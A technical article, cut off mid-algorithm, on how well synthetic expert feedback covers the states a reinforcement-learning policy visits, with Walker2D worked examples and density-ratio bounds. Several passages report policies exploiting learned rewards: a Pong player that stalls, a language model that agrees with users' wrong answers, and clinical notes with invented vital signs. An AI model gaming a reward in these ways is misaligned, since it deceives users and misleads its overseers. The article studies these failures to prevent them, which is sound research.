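# Coverage of synthetic expert feedback relative to the collected episodes in reinforcement learning

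## Expert-generated feedback and the states it is given on

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a series of decisions. The program acts in an environment and earns numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so someone has to supply information about good behaviour instead. Originally people did this, but now the information often comes from another program that already performs the task well, which researchers call an expert policy or simply an expert. The expert can show how to do the task, or redo a stretch that the program in training (the learner) did badly. Feedback that a program computes in this way is called synthetic feedback. It always concerns particular situations, and coverage is the degree to which the learner meets those situations after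 training.

### A walker that stumbles

*Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged robot from the Farama Foundation, illustrates the terms used here. Its *state* at any moment is 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles, and nine velocities. An *action* is a set of six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. Every 0.008 seconds the walker takes one action and receives a reward of 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An *episode* begins with the walker standing, torso at 1.25 metres, with random offsets of at most 0.005 in each position and velocity. It ends when the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees), or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds). A *segment* is a short stretch of an episode, such as 50 steps (0.4 seconds).

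A *policy* is the rule that picks actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines it as a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of action a in state s. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some step onward, usually with a reward k steps later multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a half-trained learner shuffles along for 300 steps, catches a toe, pitches forward, and crosses the tilt limit at step 345. The recording holds 345 state-action pairs. About 13% of them show the stumble and the rest show slow walking. Proportions like these, taken over many episodes, make up a *state-action distribution*. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, define the state part as an average over time steps. Multiplying by the policy gives the joint version:

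$$\rho_\pi(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_\pi^t(s),\qquad d_\pi(s,a)=\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here ρ^t is the distribution of states at step t when π is in control. Changing the policy alters both factors, because it changes the torques the walker applies in a given posture and therefore which postures the walker gets into.

### Two uses of feedback

One use is to fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts how good a state and action are, and then to train a policy against its predictions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two short clips of a learner's behaviour and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function r̂ to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. For segments σ¹ and σ² it sets

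$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)}$$

and training adjusts r̂ to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability given to the segment that the labeller actually preferred. If the predicted rewards sum to 12 for one segment and 10 for the other, the model gives the higher one an 88% chance of winning. The loss is then about 0.13 if the labeller agrees and 2.13 if not. *PrefMoE* (2026) still starts from the same formula and loss.

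An expert can supply a comparison directly by giving a *correction*, which is an improved version of a given segment. The two versions become a training pair, with the expert's marked as preferred. The formula uses only the sum of r̂ over each segment, so one comparison cannot identify which of 50 steps was bad. The loss also constrains r̂ only at states and actions inside the compared segments. Everywhere else r̂ is extrapolated, but the policy still trains on it.

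The other use skips the reward. *Behavioural cloning* is supervised training of a policy to copy expert actions on states the expert visited. With continuous actions such as torques, the usual loss in Santana's account is the squared distance between the expert's action and the policy's, averaged over the M recorded pairs:

$$\theta^*\approx\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert a_j-\mu(s_j,\theta)\rVert^2$$

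where μ(s, θ) is the action of a policy with parameters θ. Again, nothing pins the policy down at a state outside the list.

### Why researchers replace people, and what they assume

Comparisons from people are fairly inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and the paper puts the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36 at minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Corrections can be harder to provide. To correct the walker by hand, a person would have to set six torques 125 times a second. *ORPA* (2026), a method for adapting robot-arm policies, is motivated by the claim that corrective demonstrations by human operators take a lot of time and money.

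Human feedback is also hard to reproduce. In Christiano and colleagues' runs, one contractor strayed from the labelling schedule, which left a visible kink in the learning curve. They suggest that uneven labelling rates may have concentrated labels in narrow parts of the state space, which would be a coverage problem. In *SimPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) automate corrections for robot policies partly because changing physical conditions make comparisons between training methods unreliable. In simulation, they can give every method the same starting conditions.

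In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated five datasets of 10,000 segments for each of ten simulated tasks. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need more than 400 hours to provide comparisons alone at that scale.

Researchers assume that the expert does better than the learner from the states where they query it, which is a stronger condition than doing well from a normal start. Metz and colleagues trained five candidate experts for the walker, with average returns from about 3,100 to 5,900, and kept the best four. None is optimal, and they note that an expert may recover from a bad starting state without reaching a good return. They therefore keep a correction only if its return beats the original segment's. This filter removes bad advice but leaves gaps in the feedback, probably in states where the experts struggle.

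Wang and colleagues' scripted expert rescued 93.4% of failed runs with snapshots saved at fixed intervals and 98.9% with snapshots chosen by task stage. The remaining failures yielded no corrections. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested whether rescues were needed by replaying each alarm on a two-armed robot with and without the expert. Of 175 rescues, 87 were needed; in the other 88, the original policy recovered on its own. Letting this expert step in at every alarm lowered the success rate, even though it could read the simulator's exact state. A set of corrections can therefore seem to cover failures well when half of it covers situations from which the policy would have recovered without help.

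### Four places to put the feedback

**Labelling the states the learner visited.** The learner runs, and for each recorded state the expert names the action it would have taken, without taking it. This is the core of DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Santana describes as repeating the cycle and retraining on everything gathered so far. For the walker, the expert labels every recorded state with torques, including the 45 states of the fall. The data lack the states that would follow from the expert's advice. At step 301 the expert might throw the free leg forward, but state 302 in the data results from the learner's own torques. No state shows a walker halfway through a recovery unless the learner happens to begin one by itself.

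Restarting the expert from a saved learner state adds data on the recovery. Metz and colleagues save copies of the simulator's state while the learner runs. Later they restore a copy, let each expert act for the length of a segment, and keep the best result. If the walker is restored at step 300, the data includes states where its torso is pitched, its leg is swinging through and it is regaining balance. Fifty steps may be too few for it to return to a normal stride. The expert also leaves the learner's path immediately after the restart, so the data covers the later part of the fall only if the expert is restarted there too, and by then the walker may be unable to recover.

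In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the expert first tries the snapshot from the most advanced stage of the task, then earlier ones, and finally the initial state. Each step back makes success more likely but moves the correction further from the failure, until it is just an ordinary run from the start. *CARE* (2026) offers evidence on how much this distance matters. It compared explicit corrective training for robot policies with a rollback that returned the robot to the end of the previous stage and continued as normal. Rollback helped only a little, which the paper attributes to the policy not learning how to act in the failure state.

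The same idea works outside robotics. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have a learner start on a software bug and hand the run to a stronger model at a random turn, which spreads the handovers over the states the learner reaches. One variant in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) combines two placements of expert feedback by having the expert finish the run the learner began, while still collecting expert labels at every turn.

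**Running the expert from the normal start** needs no saved states and no learner. The walker starts upright, and a competent expert produces up to 1,000 steps of even gait per episode, most likely without catching a toe. More episodes mostly add data on the same gait. Spencer and colleagues point out that the learner has effectively no way to recover if an error takes it to a state the demonstrator never visits. Drawing extra actions from the expert does not help with this. *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) describes sampling many expert-like actions for each recorded state, which widens the range of actions and introduces the learned expert's errors, but adds no new states.

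Some methods perturb expert episodes and generate corrective actions. *MoCapAct* (2022), a dataset of simulated humanoid motion, adds random noise to the experts' actions so that the data includes states an imitator is likely to drift into, and logs the intended action beside the noisy one. *ARSTAG* (2026) disturbs episodes more strongly, by displacing a robot arm or spoiling a grasp. It then has the expert replan from there and keeps only the successful continuations, leaving the disturbance itself out of the training data. ORPA moves the objects instead and computes the correction as the action in the successful demonstration minus the action in the disturbed run.

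For the walker, one could tilt the torso by 0.2 radians in mid-stride and record the expert straightening up. This gives states near the expert's gait, along with real recoveries from them. But a caught toe combines a tilt with a blocked foot and a sudden loss of speed, which tilting the torso alone won't reproduce. Nothing ensures that the perturbations match the errors this learner makes unless someone measures those errors first.

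The label a paper gives to feedback does not determine which states the feedback is given on. A *demonstration* is a segment of expert behaviour offered as an example, with no learner segment beside it. Metz and colleagues use the same restarted expert segments as corrections when paired with the learner's segment and as demonstrations when shown alone. A demonstration in their data can therefore begin partway through a learner's mistake instead of at the normal start of an episode.

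### Three distributions

Each of these set-ups involves three state-action distributions. The first comes from the collected episodes and is fixed when they are recorded. The second comes from the states and actions in the expert's labels or segments. The third comes from the trained policy, whose performance depends on it.

Suppose the corrections work and the walker no longer trips at step 300. It now reaches step 600, perhaps at twice the speed. None of its strides there appear in the collected episodes, because the old policy always fell first or walked too slowly. If it trips at this speed, a recovery learned at a slower pace may be wrong. So even feedback on every recorded state could leave the new policy without guidance for much of its episode. Leaving out feedback on the last few steps of the old fall, however, does little harm if the new walker never falls that far.

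Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, then kept training the policy against it. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Human error cannot be the cause, because the labels in this test came from a program with access to the true reward. The comparisons were correct for early play but did not cover the way the policy played later.

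Metz and colleagues similarly warn that their own reward models are well-defined only for the trajectories in the dataset. They reduce the problem by drawing segments from 20 checkpoints spread over the experts' training, so the data ranges from clumsy to skilled behaviour. The data still doesn't cover behaviour better than the experts', and they do not expect learners to surpass the experts easily.

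In cloning, the mismatch between the states a policy meets in use and those in its training data is called *covariate shift*. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns from recorded driving that the last action predicts the next one almost perfectly. It scores well on held-out recordings, but on the road it brakes once by mistake, takes its own braking as a reason to brake, and stays stopped. Correcting for the shift requires samples of the states the trained policy will visit, which cannot be collected before that policy exists. Their method uses a simulator to collect such samples round by round and reweights old demonstrations to match, which works only if the expert visited those states at least occasionally. DAgger instead collects new labels from the expert, and Christiano and colleagues' full method collects new comparisons throughout training. In both, the newest feedback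 describes the policy as it was before the latest update.

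## How coverage is defined, measured and tied to error

Coverage compares how often the same state-action pairs occur in two distributions. Let μ(s, a) be the frequency of a state-action pair in the data that carry feedback, and d_π(s, a) its frequency when a policy π acts. The weakest useful condition is *support coverage*, which holds if μ(s, a) > 0 wherever d_π(s, a) > 0.

If support coverage fails, more data of the same sort cannot help. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves this with a task in which the agent chooses once among three actions. The dataset contains only the first action, which always earns 0. In one version of the task, the second action earns 1 and the third earns 0, and in the other version these rewards are swapped. Both versions produce the same dataset, so an algorithm must behave the same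 way in both, and in at least one of them it earns on average at least half a point less than the best action.

### From support to density ratios

A pair that makes up one billionth of the data still satisfies support coverage. The *density ratio* takes frequency into account:

$$w_\pi(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

A ratio of 20 means that the policy meets the pair 20 times as often as the data contain it. (With continuous states, as for the walker, the frequencies are probability densities.) The largest ratio over all pairs is the *concentrability coefficient*:

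$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\,w_\pi(s,a)$$

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses this definition for offline learning, which means learning from a fixed dataset with no further access to the environment. Older analyses required a bounded ratio for every possible policy. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is among the works that require it for only one policy, usually the best. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this weaker condition is necessary and sufficient: if the best policy's coefficient is finite, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to it, and if it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) still makes the same assumption.

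A maximum depends on the single worst pair, so there is also an average version. Averaging the ratio itself over the data would be pointless, because under support coverage the answer is always 1. The average version squares it first:

$$C_{\pi,2}=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[w_\pi(s,a)^2\big]}$$

C_{π,2} appears in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) and is never larger than the square root of C_π. A few state-action pairs that are extremely rare in the data can raise C_π into the millions but barely change C_{π,2}, provided that the policy also seldom visits them.

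A third option is to pick a tolerable ratio C and report how much of the policy's behaviour exceeds it. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with a leftover term κ(C), the share of the distribution of interest that falls on pairs with a ratio above C or on pairs missing from the data. This seems the most practical choice for continuous control, where a few visits outside the data are almost certain and make C_π infinite.

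### Feedback near the collected episodes, and feedback outside them

The same comparison applies to the collected episodes and the feedback, but its direction matters. One measure is how much of the collected data has feedback nearby, and the other is how much of the feedback lies outside the collected data. A high value for one doesn't imply anything about the other.

Suppose the walker falls at step 345, and an expert restarts from the saved state at step 300 and acts for 50 steps, of which only the first five stay close to the learner's path. Then 5 of the 345 collected state-action pairs, or 1.4%, have expert behaviour nearby, and 45 of the 50 expert pairs, or 90%, lie outside the collected data. If the expert instead names an action for every recorded state, all of the collected states have feedback and none of the feedback concerns a new state. But the overlap in state-action pairs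 could still be close to zero, because the expert's torques differ from the learner's. A report of coverage therefore has to specify whether it counts states or pairs.

A definition of coverage also has to specify what counts as feedback. When a correction trains a reward model, it is compared with the learner's original segment, and μ includes both. Counting the learner's last 45 steps in this way raises the share of collected pairs with feedback from 1.4% to at least 13%.

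It could be good or bad that 90% of the feedback is new, because the new pairs might show a recovery that the trained walker will need or a gait that it will never reach.

### From reward error to value error

Suppose r is the true reward, r̂ is a reward model, and ε = E_μ|r̂ − r| is the average absolute error of r̂ on its data distribution μ. The *value* J_r(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π under r. The question is how far J_r̂(π), the value r̂ predicts for π, can be from J_r(π).

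Both values concern the same policy in the same environment, so the difference is a sum of reward errors along its path:

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_r(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\hat r(s_t,a_t)-r(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The next step gathers all visits to the same pair. Early visits count for more than late ones because of the discount factor γ, so d_π has to be the discounted state-action distribution here:

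$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ), and the factor in front makes the frequencies sum to 1. Substituting gives

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\big(\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big)$$

Positive and negative errors may cancel in this sum. Taking absolute values ignores the cancellation and can only make the right-hand side larger. Finally, multiply and divide by μ, and replace the density ratio by its maximum:

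$$\sum_{s,a}d_\pi\,|\hat r-r|=\sum_{s,a}\mu\,\frac{d_\pi}{\mu}\,|\hat r-r|\;\le\;C_\pi\sum_{s,a}\mu\,|\hat r-r|=C_\pi\,\varepsilon$$

Together these steps give the bound:

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_r(\pi)\big|\le\frac{C_\pi\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose that one region, such as stumbles at high speed, contains 1% of the data and 20% of the policy's visits. The reward model is off by 1 point inside the region and exact elsewhere, so its average error is 0.01 on the data and 0.20 under the policy. The density ratio is 20 inside the region and 0.81 outside it, so C_π is 20 and the bound holds with equality. With γ = 0.99, the error in the policy's estimated value is 20 points. A walker that moves at one metre per second earns about 2 points per step, for a discounted value of about 200. An average error on the data of about 0.5% of the reward per step therefore leads to an error of about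 10% in the policy's value.

The bound describes the worst case. If the same error were in some other 1% of the data, where the ratio is 0.81, the average error under the policy would be only 0.008. If the data contained no stumbles, the error on the data would be zero, but the error under the policy would still be 0.20 and C_π would be infinite.

The average version gives a similar bound, with the root-mean-square error in place of ε. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove it for language models, where a whole response counts as one action and the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out. In the stumbling example, C_{π,2} is 2.16 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, so the bound is 0.216, just above the true value of 0.20. Tang, Chen and He also split the coefficient into a part for prompts and a part for the policy's responses,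 because the two mismatches have different remedies. The walker's ratio is likewise the product of a ratio of state frequencies and a ratio of action probabilities. For example, a ratio of 20 could come from a state that is ten times as common under the policy and an action that is twice as likely there.

The discussion so far concerns a fixed policy, but training picks the policy π̂ with the highest value under r̂. The *regret* of π̂ is how far its true value falls below that of the best policy, π*. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* under r̂, regret can arise only if r̂ underestimates the value of π* or overestimates that of π̂, so it is at most (C_π* + C_π̂)ε/(1 − γ). The data therefore have to cover both π* and π̂ for this bound to be small.

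*Pessimism* removes the second requirement. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) keep every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and score each policy under the function least favourable to it. A policy that goes outside the data then scores badly, because some function in the set gives low reward there. The data therefore need to cover only the policy one wants to match. However, the optimisation is computationally hard in general.

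A density ratio can also overstate the problem. The walker's true reward is a weighted sum of simple quantities such as uprightness and forward speed. If r̂ has that form too, feedback on slow walking can determine the weight on speed, and r̂ will be right at twice the speed, even though the ratio there is infinite. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define coverage through the spread of such features, and note that this measure can be far smaller than the maximum density ratio. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) relaxes the condition differently, by averaging over the models of the environment that remain plausible given the data. It is unclear how much either approach helps with a neural network reward model, since it may not extrapolate along the right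 features.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

The derivation treats r̂ − r as meaningful, but this difference needs careful interpretation when the reward is learned from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two predicted totals, which stays the same if a constant is added to every step of two equally long segments. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that for language models, a learned reward can at best be correct up to a separate constant for each prompt.

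Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that a uniform shift of all returns does not affect policy optimisation. Adding a constant to the reward at every step produces such a shift in their setting, where all episodes have the same length, but not for the walker, whose episodes vary in length. Suppose r̂ is the true reward minus 10 at every step. Metz and colleagues' best walking expert earned about 6 points per step, so under r̂ it would lose 4 points per step for as long as it stayed upright. The best policy under r̂ would fall over at once. Equal-length segments cannot reveal this problem, so the constant has to be determined by other means, or all episodes have to be given the same length.

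Labellers' mistakes determine the scale of r̂ if they occur at the rate that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Corrections contain no such information when the expert's version always wins. Multiplying r̂ by 10 turns a difference of 2 into 20 and lowers the loss on every correctly ordered pair, so only limits on the training or the network stop the scale from growing. The scale does not affect which policy is best under r̂ alone, but it does matter if training also penalizes leaving a reference policy, because multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 10.

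For episodes of fixed length, the repair is to measure the error after the best rescaling:

$$\varepsilon'=\min_{a>0,\,b}\;\mathbb E_\mu\big|a\,\hat r+b-r\big|$$

The function a·r̂ + b ranks policies exactly as r̂ does, so the regret bound holds with ε′ in place of ε.

Predicting comparisons well does not guarantee a small ε′. Suppose a model overrates every step on the left leg by 1 and underrates every step on the right leg by 1. In segments with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel, so the totals and comparisons are correct. But a policy that hops on its left leg collects only overrated steps, so the model overrates its total.

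Coverage of whole segments or episodes may therefore matter, and it is a much stronger requirement than coverage of individual steps. Suppose that at each of 50 steps the data contain a certain action half the time and the policy always takes it. The density ratio at each step is 2, but the ratio for the whole sequence is 2^50, or about 10^15. Zhan and colleagues prove that such a gap can occur for any number of steps, and that step-by-step coverage is not enough in their setting, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from their result that offline learning from preferences is strictly harder than ordinary offline learning.

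Ren and Xie get a more favorable result with an algorithm that learns from comparisons, whose regret depends on step-by-step coverage and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The results probably differ because the pairs are drawn differently. Ren and Xie draw both episodes of a pair independently from a single policy that depends only on the current state, while Zhan and colleagues allow two different distributions and require only one of them to cover the target. It would be risky to assume that Ren and Xie's result applies to corrections, which are closer to the setting of Zhan and colleagues because the learner and the expert follow different distributions.

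### Low training error with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when a small error on the data guarantees a small regret. If the data give every state-action pair some positive probability, then for any limit on regret, a low enough error keeps the regret below it. But the error has to shrink along with the probability of the rarest pair, so with a million equally common pairs, the average error must be on the order of one in a million.

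The guarantee can fail for any fixed error ε. Suppose the pairs a bad policy visits make up less than a share ε of the data, and r̂ matches the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives the highest possible reward. The average error is below ε, as a fraction of the reward's range, but the bad policy earns the maximum at every step under r̂ and is therefore optimal under it.

Better data collection cannot always prevent this. If a task has more than 1/ε bad policies that share no state-action pairs, at least one of them must make up less than a fraction ε of any dataset. At an average error of 1%, 101 such policies are enough. The same argument applies to comparisons, because a reward model that is accurate on nearly all steps also predicts nearly all comparisons correctly.

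This is a statement about what could happen, since a trained network's errors may not fall on the pairs that some bad policy visits. But policy training searches for high predicted reward, so it is likely to find some of these errors if they exist.

Regularisation here means penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Fluri and colleagues find that with regularisation, a sufficiently low error still guarantees low regret, but for a fixed error, some data distributions still allow high regret.

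Even with the penalty, a reward error on a rare answer can greatly change the trained policy, as a case with one prompt and two answers shows. The good answer has a true reward of 1 and the bad one 0, and the reference policy gives the bad one once in 10,000 times. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained policy gives the bad answer half the time if r̂ is 0.92 higher for it than for the good one. The error on the bad answer is then 1.92, but it adds only about 0.0002 to the average error. If the bad answer is 100 times rarer still, r̂ has to be 1.38 higher for it, and the average error falls to about 0.000002. As the bad answer becomes rarer, the error needed grows only logarithmically, while the chance of seeing that error in the data falls in direct proportion.

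Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's output is bounded, the penalty also bounds the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. However, a modest divergence still permits huge density ratios. For example, a response that the reference policy produces 4.5 times in a million can make up 10% of the trained policy's responses, a ratio of about 22,000, with a divergence of only 0.9.

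They also show that the penalty's effect depends on which responses it applies to. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and its implicit penalty applies only to recorded responses. The trained policy can therefore move probability to responses outside the data without being penalised. Song and colleagues added a penalty on fresh samples from the policy. For a summarisation model with 1.4 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%.

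### Choosing where to collect feedback

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, measured the effect of a rare error directly. A language model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and a judge model rewarded agreement with the user. The answering model was wrong 3.1% of the time, so labels on typical answers rarely exposed the judge's mistake. Optimising against the judge raised the error rate to 37.7%, making wrong answers 12 times as common, much like the stumbles in the example above.

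Their remedy is to consider every policy that training might plausibly produce, find the highest probability that any of them gives to each output, and collect labels in proportion to that probability. They prove that no other data distribution has a smaller worst-case density ratio. In the trivia task, 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, compared with 2.1% for 256 labels chosen this way. The method assumes that the true reward is not too far from the judge's, which is typically impossible to check.

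They repeated the comparison on a more realistic task, writing clinical notes, with only eight labelled notes per condition. The judge rewarded notes for documenting vital signs, including invented ones. Training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the labels were on ordinary notes, but lowered it to 1.0% when they were on the chosen notes. The labels here were also synthetic, because a stronger language model provided them in place of physicians.

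*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines *coverability* as the lowest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could reach for a set of policies. If three policies go to three separate regions, the best choice is to put a third of the feedback in each, which gives a worst-case ratio of 3. With a thousand such policies, the lowest possible ratio is 1,000.

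Collecting feedback in rounds avoids the need to cover every possibility in advance. Kim and colleagues analyse DPO with comparisons on responses from the current policy. If each batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. Ignoring constants, the number of comparisons needed is the initial coverage coefficient times the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the accuracy sought. For a method restricted to the initial policy's responses, it can be the same coefficient times 1/ε². At an accuracy of 0.01, the logarithm is 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000. The proof assumes policies of a simple linear form and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The first batch must also be large enough to make up for the initial policy's poor coverage, so finding a rare but important behaviour still takes many comparisons.

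### Estimating coverage from samples

In practice μ and d_π are available only as samples. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute the concentrability coefficient of the best policy exactly, because that policy is unknown. This leaves only approximate diagnostics.

**Counting distinct pairs** works for small discrete tasks such as a maze. The walker's state and action together have 23 numbers, and dividing each into ten intervals gives 10^23 cells. A dataset of 10,000 segments of 50 steps has only 500,000 pairs, so nearly every pair would have its own cell and the count would about equal the size of the dataset. Wider intervals lower the count, but then the result depends mostly on the width. The count also doesn't show whether two datasets contain the same pairs.

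A classifier can estimate the density ratio if it is trained to predict whether a pair came from the policy or the data, using equal numbers of each. A perfect classifier would output p = d_π/(d_π + μ), so the ratio d_π/μ equals p/(1 − p). For the stumbles, p is 0.952 and the ratio is 20. The estimate becomes unreliable where coverage is poor, because outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same but correspond to ratios of 99 and 999. If a region makes up one in 100,000 pairs of the data, a sample of 10,000 will most likely contain none of them, and a ratio of 20,000 then looks the same as an infinite one. With many dimensions, the classifier may also separate the two sources by a detail irrelevant to the reward, such as slightly noisier torques, making coverage look poor where the reward model would work well.

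Importance weights are easier to compute for language models, because the model gives the probability of a response directly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses these weights to correct a reward model for the shift in distribution. Weighting reduces the *effective sample size*, which is the number of pairs divided by the average squared ratio. In the stumbling example, 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 2,150.

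**Nearest-neighbour precision and recall** come from the evaluation of image generators and closely match the two questions about collected episodes and feedback. Each feedback point gets a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other feedback points, and recall is the share of collected points that fall inside at least one ball. Precision is the share of feedback points that fall inside balls built the same way around the collected points, so 1 minus precision estimates how much of the feedback is new. Work on robot pretraining uses nearest-neighbour ratios for a similar purpose.

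These measures depend on what "near" means. Joint velocities vary much more than torques, so they dominate the distance unless the data are rescaled. A more basic problem is that distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. For points with independent standard normal coordinates, the typical distance between two points in 23 dimensions is 6.8, with a spread of about 15%. In 1,000 dimensions, a plausible size for a neural network's embedding, the spread is only 2%, so the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point. Real data usually vary along far fewer directions, which helps, but the ball around an isolated point is still huge and can make a lot of empty space look covered. Precision and recall also measure something closer to support than to frequency, so a region with 1% of the data and 20% of the visits can count as fully covered.

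**The Fréchet distance** summarises each dataset by the mean m and covariance Σ of its embeddings, and then compares the summaries:

$$F^2=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Researchers also apply it to the runs of software agents. It needs no density ratio and gives a single number, but the number is the same in both directions. To see the consequence, describe each visit in the example by one coordinate, 1 for a stumble and 0 for anything else, and then exchange the data and the policy:

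| Measure | Stumbles: 1% of data, 20% of visits | Stumbles: 20% of data, 1% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Support coverage | yes | yes |
| Maximum density ratio | 20 | 1.24 |
| Average version | 2.16 | 1.11 |
| Effective size of 10,000 pairs | 2,150 | 8,160 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 0.126 | 0.126 |

The Fréchet distance does not distinguish the badly placed feedback in the left column from the nearly ideal feedback in the right one. It can be zero even for datasets that share no points, if their means and covariances match. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions also has about 500,000 separate covariances to estimate, so small samples give unreliable values.

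*Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) provides a test of how well such summaries predict training results. It compares real data from a simulated running robot with artificial data from three kinds of generative model, one dimension at a time. A diffusion model scored 0.989 for similarity, a generative adversarial network 0.959 and a variational autoencoder 0.942. Policies trained on the artificial data with one standard algorithm scored 45.9, 24.3 and 27.1 respectively. The adversarial network's similarity was only 0.03 below the diffusion model's, but its policies scored almost 50% lower, and they also scored below the autoencoder's policies despite the autoencoder's lower similarity.

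For the walker, they also measured the distance from each synthetic point to the nearest real one and checked each synthetic point against the simulator. The diffusion model's points were generally further from the real data than points made by adding random noise, but more accurate. Distance from the real data is therefore a poor guide to whether a synthetic point is wrong.

When the simulator can compute the true reward, as it can for the walker, one can measure the error in r̂ without density ratios by running the trained policy, adjusting r̂ for shift and scale, and averaging |r̂ − r| over the states and actions in the run. In the stumbling example this gives 0.20. The estimate applies only to the policy that produced the run, so each further round of training requires a new estimate.

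## Corrections and demonstrations generated from saved states in simulated control tasks

Restarting an expert from a saved state puts it in exactly the situation the learner was in. Metz and colleagues did this in ten simulated tasks. In six of them, a simulated body has to move forward in the MuJoCo physics simulator (HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid). One is a robot-arm task from the MetaWorld collection, and three are driving tasks (merging, fast highway driving and a roundabout).

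### Where the learner's segments come from

Twenty checkpoints, which are copies of the four experts' networks saved during training, serve as the learner. Each checkpoint acts for a fixed number of steps, and the program saves a copy of the simulator's state before every action. It then cuts the recordings into segments that start at random points and last 50 steps, or fewer if the episode ends first. If all checkpoints contribute equally, each supplies 500 of a dataset's 10,000 segments. Each task has five datasets to account for random variation in sampling.

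According to the Farama Foundation, a state in the MuJoCo tasks consists of the positions and velocities of the body parts and joints, and only the start of an episode is random. Two runs from the same saved state therefore differ only because the policies choose different actions. For the walker, the saved state holds the 17 numbers that the policy receives plus the distance travelled, which the Farama Foundation's default settings omit from the policy's input.

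### From a saved state to a correction

Algorithm 2 in the paper's appendix turns these saved states into feedback. It begins with an empty list of demonstrations and an empty list of corrections, and then does the following for each learner segment:

1. Clear the list of candidate segments and the list of their returns.
2. Restore the state in which the learner's segment began. This happens again for every expert, so all four start from the same posture and speed.
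3. Let the expert choose an action, advance the simulator by one step, and store the state, the action and the reward. Repeat until there are 50 steps.
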